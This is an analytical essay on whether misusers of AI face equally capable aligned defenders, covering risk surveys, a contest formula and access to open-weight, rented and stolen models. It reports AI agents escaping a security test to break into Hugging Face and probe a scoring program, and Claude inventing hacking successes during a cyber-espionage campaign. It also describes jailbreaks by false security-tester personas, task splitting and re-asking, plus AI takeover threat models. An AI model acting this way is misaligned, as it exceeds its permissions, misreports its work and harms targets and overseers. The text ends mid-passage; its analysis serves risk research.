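# The argument that human misusers of AI, unlike misaligned AI, face equally capable aligned defenders

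## Misuse, misalignment and how estimates divide the risk between them

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence usually distinguish misalignment from misuse. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In misuse, an AI system obeys a person or group who directs it to cause serious harm or seize power. Some people who consider misalignment the larger danger argue that a misuser would face states and companies with AI about as capable as the misuser's own, whereas a failure of alignment might leave nobody with AI that obeys them. How much this argument needs to explain depends on how large each danger is, and the published estimates are harder to interpret than they appear.

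In a small case of misalignment in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a computer-security test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) cites the breach as new material for the debate about what can go wrong. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The breach did not lead to a catastrophe, but the agents pursued something their developer did not intend, and the worry about misalignment is that far more capable systems will do the same with far more at stake.

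The standard example of misuse is still hypothetical. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported in July 2026 that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private about the worst risk names a killer pathogen. In the column's scenario, a hostile state or a well-funded individual uses a powerful model to work out which genetic changes would make a known pathogen spread faster or resist treatment. The model, which obeys the attacker throughout, generates candidates, the attacker makes them with cheap gene-editing tools, and the disease spreads before health agencies can identify it. Axios calls this plausible rather than likely.

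Aligned AI reliably tries to do what the people in charge of it intend, whether their aims are good or bad. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may disempower humanity, which the paper calls an AGI takeover catastrophe. An aligned AGI gives whoever controls it more power than anyone has ever held, and plausibly no human can be trusted with that much, so the risk is an AGI misuse catastrophe.

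### Two kinds of misuser

The misuser in that dilemma is a ruler of some sort, while the one in the Axios column is closer to a terrorist. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objects to using one word for both. He distinguishes weak actors who gain destructive capabilities from powerful actors who gain more power over others.

Shlegeris's example of a weak actor is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a biological weapon beyond its own skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried seriously to make such weapons and failed, and AI might supply what a group like that lacked. Shlegeris considers this gain in destructive power a huge problem only if AI does not strengthen everyone else's defences to match. His examples of powerful actors are a head of government who stages a coup from within and then uses AI surveillance to keep the regime in place, and the chief executive of an AI company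 who uses its systems to make himself dictator.

The remedies differ as well. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or remove dangerous knowledge from its training data, and both steps hinder a terrorist who has only a customer's access. They do little against people with full authority over the model. To guard against those people, Shlegeris recommends transparency about what happens inside AI companies and security against insiders. One reader replied that refusals might hamper even a chief executive, who would need to obtain a version of the model without them, and that a company can guard that version. Shlegeris also complains of a bait and switch, in which people justify work on misuse by pointing to terrorists and then talk as if the same work also addressed the risk from would-be dictators.

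His complaint also applies to numerical estimates. A figure for "misuse" may include terrorists, dictators or both, and a reason to think terrorists would lose is not by itself a reason to think a dictator with the world's best AI would lose.

### Why the shares depend on the outcome

A risk allocation divides the total estimated risk from AI among misalignment, misuse and seizure of power by humans. It means very little unless the estimator specifies which outcome it covers.

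Misalignment's share of the risk depends on which outcome is counted, even if the forecaster's probabilities stay the same. In an invented example, a forecaster puts 10% on a takeover by misaligned AI, 5% on a lasting seizure of power by a group of people, and 10% on an AI-assisted attack that kills more than a million people but from which civilisation recovers. She assumes that at most one of these happens. If the outcome counted is a permanent loss of control by most of humanity, misalignment accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points, or two thirds. If it is extinction, misalignment accounts for all of the risk, since neither of the human-made disasters kills everyone. If it is a million deaths, misalignment accounts for 10 of 20 points, or half, assuming that every AI takeover kills at least that many people and the seizure of power kills fewer.

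Even for misalignment alone, the risk estimate depends heavily on which outcome is counted. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs outside any human group's control seized effectively all power. He guesses about half of everyone alive in expectation, with a 25% chance of literal extinction. A 10% risk of takeover would then mean a 2.5% risk of extinction. He reasons that keeping humans alive would take a minute fraction of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, probably well under a billionth, so even a very slight motive to do so might be enough. Greenblatt thinks such a motive is about 85% likely. A commenter who shared many of his intuitions would not go above 10–15%, and anyone who agrees with the commenter should expect most takeovers to end in extinction. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort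 and the topic very speculative.

### Estimates that separate the causes

Many of the best-known estimates do not separate misuse from misalignment. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the risk at 10–25%. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his figure among estimates of extinction from loss of control over superintelligent AI, but with a note that it includes "intentional misuse".

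The closest thing to a full division of the risk comes from a survey that is now dated. In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues, in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the explanation. Seventy-five replied. Three scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The others were a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse outside such a war, and a catch-all "other". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents' median total for the three misalignment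 scenarios was 50%.

That looks like half for misalignment and about a tenth for misuse, but the rest could be classified differently. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin adds the medians for war, misuse and "other" and counts the total, around 40%, as "misuse risks", by which he means any existential catastrophe that comes from human decisions rather than an AI takeover. His scenarios include cascading infrastructure failures and the slow erosion of shared truth, where often nobody intended a disaster. The share for misuse can therefore be a tenth or two fifths on the same set of answers, depending on how one classifies war and accidents.

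The respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The definition of the outcome was also very broad. Clarke and colleagues confirmed to a critic that they meant to include a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built it in time, but they doubted that many respondents had such cases in mind.

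Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more recent estimate that only partly separates misuse from misalignment. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If humanity gets past that, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential, whether from partly misaligned AI, AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war. That 30% applies to the remaining 80%, so it adds 24 percentage points, for a total of 44%. He does not divide the 24 points by cause, so human causes could make up over half of the total or very little of it. He also thinks that even a successful coup would mostly turn out fine, because a perfectly secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason to be brutal. Someone who shared his beliefs but counted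 the coup itself as the catastrophe would attribute a larger share of the risk to seizure of power.

Estimates of the risk from misuse are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the Axios column, was written by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm for the period to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.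 The experts answered once assuming that governments and firms carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

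(The 17% adds back the 8 points by which precautions lowered the misalignment figure.)

The estimate for weapons is slightly higher than the one for misalignment, and its 95% confidence interval under current practice runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The "dangerous capabilities" row can't be assigned to either misuse or misalignment, because it covers AI that could cause mass harm through deception, weapons design or cyber-offence, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. "Power centralization" is also broader than a seizure of power, since it includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap and that catastrophes from different causes are likely to be correlated, so adding up the rows would not give each category's share of the total risk.

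The threshold matters more than any of this. A single cyberattack could cause $100 billion in damage without killing anyone or affecting whether humanity survives. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%. The gap is very large, though the difference in definition does not explain all of it, because different people made those forecasts. The five-year window also leaves out anything AI might do after 2030, when many people who fear a takeover expect the worst of it. The study is good evidence that experts take AI-enabled weapons seriously, but weak evidence about who or what might end human control of the future.

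Other surveys ask only for the top cause, which doesn't show how respondents would divide the risk. A person who thought misalignment made up 60% of the danger and misuse 40% would vote for misalignment every time. This is one reason for caution about *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which surveyed 241 language models. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment was 10%. In 88% of answers, the model picked loss of control over AI as the most likely primary cause, and the models almost never picked malicious use. Kauk also doubts that these are independent judgements, since they plausibly echo what people have written, including expert polls.

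Human researchers can instead be more worried about misuse than misalignment. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey of AI researchers in general, in which only 3% worried most about out-of-control AI that threatens human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse. The survey asked for their main worry about AI of any kind, and the options also included misinformation and jobs.

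### The 2026 Summit survey

In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not ask for causes, so these estimates don't show how respondents would divide the risk between misuse and misalignment.

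Respondents also rated where the community should direct more or fewer resources "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, for instance a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. These scores concern the next unit of money or effort, so they don't show that respondents think human takeover is now the bigger risk. Someone who believes that misalignment accounts for 80% of the risk, but already gets 95% of the funding, should answer "less". One respondent said their answers reflected what seemed most neglected. The negative score came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

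Commenters objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, which represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject, and that prominent members had promoted the risk of AI-enabled human takeover as a priority in widely read memos. The same commenter found the resources question ambiguous, because some people may have voted for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget and had to mark something down. Another thought the meeting was too large for its average to represent the views of the field's leading thinkers, and named schools of thought that differ from the dominant one, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An organiser accepted that there was some selection but said that attendees' own votes had soon decided which memos became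 prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them.

One respondent's reasons are more informative than the averages. This person wanted the community to spend less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national-security agencies were likely to deal with it in the near term. They wanted more effort spent on the danger of authoritarian states, because those same agencies were its likely source.

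## The argument and its premises

The respondent who would leave bioterrorists to the national-security agencies was relying on part of a longer argument, in which a terrorist with good AI would face agencies with AI at least as good, and would probably lose. Other people have stated other parts, but apparently nobody who publishes a risk allocation has written out the whole argument, so the numbered version here is a reconstruction.

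1. A misuser has AI that obeys, and directs it to cause serious harm or seize power.
2. Defenders have aligned AI about as capable as the misuser's, or better (parity).
3. Stopping an attack does not take vastly more effort than launching one (a tolerable offence-defence balance).
4. Defenders use enough of their AI against the attack in time (action).
5. Misusers do not combine their AI into a force that rivals the defenders' (no coordinated adversaries).
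6. So the misuser will probably lose.
7. If alignment fails, it may fail in most capable AI systems at once, including the defenders' own, and those systems may act together. Nobody would then have aligned AI to fight back with.
8. So misaligned AI is more likely than a human misuser to gain a decisive advantage, and misalignment accounts for more of the risk.

Words like "vastly" and "enough" refer to quantities that nobody has measured. Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another, but if any of the four fails badly, the misuser can win even if the other three hold.

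### How each premise can fail

Suppose one company builds AI years ahead of everyone else's, and its chief executive secretly directs it to take over the government. Even if attack is no easier than defence, the army responds at once with everything it has, and he has no allies, he may still win because the army's AI cannot predict what his will do. *Misalignment or misuse?*, by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, quotes the philosopher Simon Friederich on the power that a monopoly or near-monopoly of aligned AGI could give people. The argument excludes such cases by assuming parity, meaning that the defenders' AI is as capable as the misuser's.

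The offence-defence balance can favour attackers even when everyone has the same AI. If a terrorist released an engineered virus, health agencies could put all their AI to work within the hour and design a vaccine in a day. But factories would need months to make billions of doses, and the virus would need only weeks to cross the world. Shlegeris is referring to cases like this when he says that amplified harm is a huge problem only if AI does not also amplify defence.

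A failure to act is different because the defence exists but nobody uses it. For example, criminals might use AI to attack a power grid when the country's AI companies have models that could find and fix the vulnerabilities in an afternoon. If the grid's operators have never given those models access to their systems, and the companies have no authority to step in, the power could go out before lawyers for both sides agree on terms.

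In a final hypothetical case, the police and their AI would beat any single extremist group, but several hundred groups strike on the same day under a common plan. No group has better AI than the police, but together the groups have as much AI as the police, who have to defend everywhere.

### Who has stated which part

The closest published match to the first six steps is a short passage in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* by Boaz Barak (2026), who works at OpenAI and Harvard. Barak models attacker and defender as players in a game. Standard game theory assumes that both players know every available move and have all the computing power they need. Barak points out that a much more intelligent player can predict the other's strategy, apart from any random choices in it, and can make moves the other is unaware of. He then supposes that intelligence scales with computing power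 and that good actors have far more computing power than bad ones. If the good actors also use it wisely, he argues, many settings will come to favour defence.

The argument depends mostly on its conditions. A large lead in compute gives the good actors at least equal capability, even against misusers who join forces, provided the lead is over all of them combined. Wise use is roughly what the reconstruction calls action. "Many settings" allows for exceptions, and Barak mentions biological weapons as a possible one. He is less sure of the balance between attack and defence there than in cybersecurity, which he thinks probably favours defence. The phrase "good actors" is harder to define. If the people with the most compute are the misusers, the same lead works against everyone else. Barak worries about that too, and wants legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong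 AI of their own.

If AI turns out badly, he expects a "hot mess" of several causes, and he does not conclude that misalignment is the larger danger. He also doubts that misaligned systems will act together, at least on present evidence. He thinks current models' failures stay close to the task they are given, so people can still use one model to monitor another, though he can't rule out that more capable models will scheme.

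An older idea, from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), gives a general reason to expect parity to protect people. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they could use for many different ends. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed win in certain board games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

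Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI and each following its strategy. They should then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. This reasoning fails if the unaligned AI can hide and then kill everyone else, because the 99 groups would die before they could use the same strategy. For the same reason, having equally capable defenders protects against misusers only if the argument's other premises also hold.

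Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, objects that the two sides are not alike even when they have equal resources. Dai argues that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and plans for them with all its ability, and that unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replies that the AI that people deployed would learn from an even smarter AI, and so would know everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are worth having. He concedes another weakness, which is that some people may hand their resources to unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

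Dai's objection matters less when the attacker is a human misuser. The misuser's AI, like the defenders' AI, obeys someone who makes mistakes and can't follow every subtle plan, so both sides are handicapped. If Dai is right, a misaligned AI would be a harder opponent than a misuser with the same resources, which is a reason to worry more about misalignment than misuse even if only one system is misaligned.

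### A formula for the contest

Economists who study conflict often describe a fight by comparing the effort on each side. A simple formula of that kind shows how the premises combine. Let p be the probability that a misuser wins a contest for control:

p = θA / (θA + wD)

A is the AI capacity the attacker directs, counting both quantity and quality. D is the aligned capacity of everyone else. The mobilised share, w, is the fraction of D that defenders use against the attack in time. The attacker's advantage per unit, θ (theta), is the number of units of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack.

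Suppose the world has 1,000 units of AI capacity. The misuser has 1 and everyone else has 999, defenders mobilise a tenth of theirs, and neither side has an advantage per unit. Then p = 1 / (1 + 99.9), or about 1%. All these numbers are invented, as are the others in this table:

| Situation | A | D | w | θ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 999 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |
| One misuser has most of the AI | 900 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 99% |
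| Attack is 100 times as effective as defence | 1 | 999 | 0.1 | 100 | 50% |
| Defenders mobilise only a thousandth | 1 | 999 | 0.001 | 1 | 50% |
| A hundred misusers join forces | 100 | 900 | 0.1 | 1 | 53% |
| Attack is ten times as effective, but defenders mobilise everything | 1 | 999 | 1 | 10 | 1% |

The misuser's odds of winning are the ratio of θA to wD, so doubling θ or halving w doubles the odds. The last row has the same p as the baseline because a tenfold increase in w offsets a tenfold increase in θ. Two people can therefore agree that a misuser has a 1% chance of winning while disagreeing about how easy attack is and how quickly governments would respond. Errors in θ and w can also multiply, so someone who accepts the baseline but has underestimated θ and overestimated w, each by a factor of ten, should have said 50%.

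The formula describes a contest in which one side ends up in control, so it fits an attempted coup much better than a pandemic. A terrorist who wants to kill a million people can succeed without overpowering the defenders' combined AI. One attack that gets past them is enough, and the chance of that could be far above p.

Even for a coup, the 1% baseline depends on how decisive a lead is. Squaring θA and wD makes a lead more decisive and lowers the baseline to about 0.01%. Taking their square roots leaves more to luck and raises it to about 9%. The formula also assumes that capacity adds up, so that many weaker systems can match one stronger system. There is reason to doubt this when the gap in intelligence is large, given Barak's point about moves the other side is unaware of.

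The probability is for a single attempt. If a hundred misusers each make one independent attempt with the baseline 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Defenders would presumably learn from the failures, which would lower the figure, but it could still be likely that at least one misuser succeeds even though each would probably fail.

### Whether the comparison is fair

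The formula does not depend on who is behind the attack. A misaligned AI with 1 unit of capacity, facing 999 units of aligned AI under the baseline conditions, also has about a 1% chance of winning. If a shared flaw in training instead turns 990 of the 1,000 units against people, and those systems act together, they have a 99% chance of winning even if defenders mobilise all of the remaining 10 units. In the formula, the difference between these two cases comes entirely from how much AI goes wrong together.

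One could reach the same conclusion unfairly by imagining a misuser with ordinary resources and a misaligned AI with overwhelming ones. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily, by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces a much more complicated choice.

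Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a version of the comparison themselves when they argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Whether misuse happens depends on who has access to AGI, what other resources they have and how closely others watch them. By contrast, once someone releases a powerful enough model that aims to disempower humanity, society "by assumption" can't restrain it, so this half of the comparison follows directly from the assumption. They also point out that anyone who believes a misaligned AGI could disempower humanity should believe that people in control of an aligned one could do the same. A defender of the argument has to reply that those people, unlike the misaligned AGI, would have rivals with comparable AI.

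### Two different worlds

Large-scale misuse and AI takeover also arise mostly under different conditions. A takeover requires AI that doesn't obey people, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that people can't use AGI to establish a dictatorship if they can't control it.

The relative size of the risks from misalignment and misuse depends on how likely alignment is to fail, as well as on who would win in each case. Suppose half of all alignment failures lead to a takeover, and a misuser permanently seizes control in a tenth of the worlds where alignment succeeds. If alignment has a 20% chance of failing, misalignment contributes 10 percentage points of risk and misuse contributes 8. If the chance of failure is only 5%, misalignment contributes 2.5 points and misuse 9.5. The two risks are equal when the chance is one in six. A person can accept that a misuser would probably lose and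 that misaligned AI would be harder to beat, and still consider misuse the larger danger because they think alignment is likely to succeed.

Efforts to keep defenders ahead can also change the chance that alignment fails. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* describes the reasoning of people at an AI company who consider the company responsible and worry mainly about misuse. It makes sense for them to race towards a defensive AGI powerful enough to prevent disaster, and to release as little as possible on the way. But for someone who worries about accidents and thinks alignment is hard, racing is one of the worst things a company can do. In the example with a 20% chance of failure, the total risk is 18 points. If racing halves the danger from misusers but raises the chance of failure to 30%, the total rises to 18.5 points, so the world is slightly less safe even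 though the defenders are stronger.

In practice, the line between the worlds is blurred because AI can be partly aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that even partial alignment might permit a single catastrophic act of misuse. They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match its users' current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI's goals change along with its users' goals. A dictator who must run a country for decades needs something close to dynamic alignment, while a terrorist might need an AI to obey for only a few weeks.

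In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AIs become agents, he argues, people will misuse them by telling them to act on their own. An attack could then begin with a human order and continue after the human has lost control. Any allocation between misuse and misalignment requires deciding where to count such a case, and the argument about defenders does not settle that. The outcome depends on whether other people still have AI that obeys them.

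### Whether better alignment strengthens both sides

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mainly argue that progress on alignment can increase the danger of misuse. Friederich argues that this follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI would help operators with bad aims too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the definition alone proves it. If developers aligned an AGI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, it would have nobody outside that group to disregard. Whether progress on alignment increases the danger of misuse therefore depends on how alignment techniques work in practice.

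One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Another is representation engineering, which changes patterns of activity inside the model to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power. People can use either technique for good or bad aims. A small amount of further training can also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. People's access to a model limits which of these methods they can use. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it, but representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. For now, only the developer has that access, unless the model is open-weight or someone steals it.

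These techniques also make the defenders' AI more useful. Suppose only part of anyone's AI capacity reliably does what its user wants, and better alignment doubles that part for everybody. A and D both double, so their ratio stays the same and a misuser's chance in any one contest stays at 1%. The total risk can still rise, because people who could not get AI to carry out a plan before may now try. If the number of separate attempts goes from one to twenty, the chance that at least one succeeds goes from 1% to about 18%.

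Better alignment may also help attackers and defenders unequally. A hospital or ministry with lawful aims already has models that mostly do what it asks, while a terrorist runs into refusals. A cheap way to retrain an open-weight model therefore helps the terrorist a great deal and the hospital very little. Greater reliability probably favours defenders. An attacker who needs only one success can tolerate AI that fails nine times in ten, but a power grid operator could not sensibly rely on such a system for defence. The effect depends on which part of alignment improves, so it is too crude to claim that alignment in general helps attackers, or that it helps both sides equally.

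Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see reason to give governance more weight than narrow technical measures. For example, requiring outside risk assessments before a company releases a model may well reduce the risks of both misuse and AI takeover. Among technical approaches, they consider robustness research a good candidate for easing the conflict between reducing one risk and reducing the other. This research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which could stop users from tricking the model without giving them a new way to steer it. They are more wary of corrigibility, which means letting people correct an AI, because whoever takes control of a corrigible system can redirect it too.

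*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) focuses on the misusers. It uses the term "bad principal problem" for the danger that malicious people will have powerful AI aligned to them. Its proposals include blocking their access to large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models, both of which would reduce A. Hardening society against attack, for instance by fixing software flaws, would reduce θ, and criminal penalties might reduce the number of attempts. Limits on open release have a drawback that the formula doesn't show, because D counts all aligned AI outside the attacker's hands, whoever owns it. If a few companies and governments hold nearly all of it, a terrorist faces overwhelming opposition, but one of those companies or governments could itself become the misuser, which would make D much smaller.

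## Whether defenders have AI as capable as the misuser's

A would-be misuser who does not already run an AI company can get a capable model in four ways: rent one from its developer, download an open-weight one, steal a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), or train one. These routes differ in how far the misuser's AI lags behind the best AI, and in who can monitor the misuse and stop it.

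### Renting a supervised model

A misuser who rents access to a model can use AI almost as capable as the defenders'. Customers usually get this access through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. They never hold a copy of the model, so the developer can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, contrast this continuing control with publishing a model, which nobody can reverse.

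Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the attacks in mid-September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The first targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

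The operators chose the targets, and their software split each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. They also got past Claude's training to refuse such work by posing as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The operators mainly approved steps such as exploiting a weakness or taking data out. In one example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

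The persistence of the activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and warned victims and the authorities. Its investigators used Claude heavily to analyse the data, so the attacker and the defender had the same AI. In the contest formula, a ban reduces the misuser's rented capacity A to zero. But the bans came after the successful break-ins, and there are signs that the operators had already passed their access to other teams. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, and a banned group can try another company's model.

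This is the company's own account of a campaign it caught, so the account can't show how many others went unnoticed. GTG-1002 was not the last group of its kind, since a public catalogue of security reports lists Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 under 37 other group labels.

### Downloading an open-weight model

With an open-weight model there is no account to ban. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI also met few refusals in its tests. One model occasionally declined a task, and the testers got round that by asking again.

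A misuser who relies on open-weight models is limited to less capable AI, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate that the delay had averaged four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The confidence interval for a single model's score spans about ten points, which is wider than the gap, though an error that affects all models equally would not change the gap.

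AISI looked only at hacking, and compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, although AISI treats the exercise as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few exercises of this kind.

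A newer figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on a version of Epoch's index that measures hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, also contains an older estimate for general capability.

| Measured by | Published | Ability | Open-weight lag |
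|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | about 4 months |
| AISI, models of January–September 2025 | July 2026 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures show open models' lag in hacking getting shorter, but Barry's later figure doesn't continue the trend. The tests differ and each result rests on one or two models, so it is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking or growing. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July figures did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from early 2026, before those jumps, if Barry counts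 back from its announcement in August.

Individual tests can make the gap look much smaller or much larger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, The Geek's Russian-language article *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* described tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, where an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and an OpenAI model that only trusted partners may use completed 81%.

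Other tests suggest a larger gap between open and closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. According to the news site The Decoder, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. CAISI had earlier judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Open models seem closer to the closed ones at finding flaws than at building complete attacks on them.

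The best single estimate of the lag seems to be about half a year, but it covers only hacking, and AISI explicitly warns against applying its results to other abilities. For biological weapons, the case that worries many people most, the general estimate of a four-month lag is a much rougher guide.

The lag is also a poor measure of what a person can run at home, because the best open models need expensive hardware. But in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A developer who blogs as jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-flash, a version of Z.ai's model, around the clock to carry out attacks with hardly any human involvement.

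### Stealing or training a model

A thief who copies the weights of a frontier model starts with a model as capable as the developer's, and falls behind only as the developer trains better ones. Pilz and colleagues think competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to steal weights. Only the developer can prevent the theft, so *Safeguarding the Safeguards* recommends strong information security around model weights. Once the weights are stolen, the developer has no more control over the copy than over a model whose weights it had published.

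The thief still needs computers to run the stolen model. Pilz and colleagues write that a few cloud companies probably own a large share of the world's AI computing power. These companies could check who their customers are, look for suspicious activity and shut down a model that is causing harm. Amazon set a partial precedent when it refused to host the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These measures would not stop a state with its own data centres.

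Training a frontier model takes the most money. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, which a government or large company could afford but almost no terrorist group could. Pilz and colleagues expect authoritarian states and irresponsible companies to get much closer to the frontier than individuals can. But the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

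It might seem that falling costs must eventually give everyone the same AI. Pilz and colleagues built a simple model to show why they need not:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

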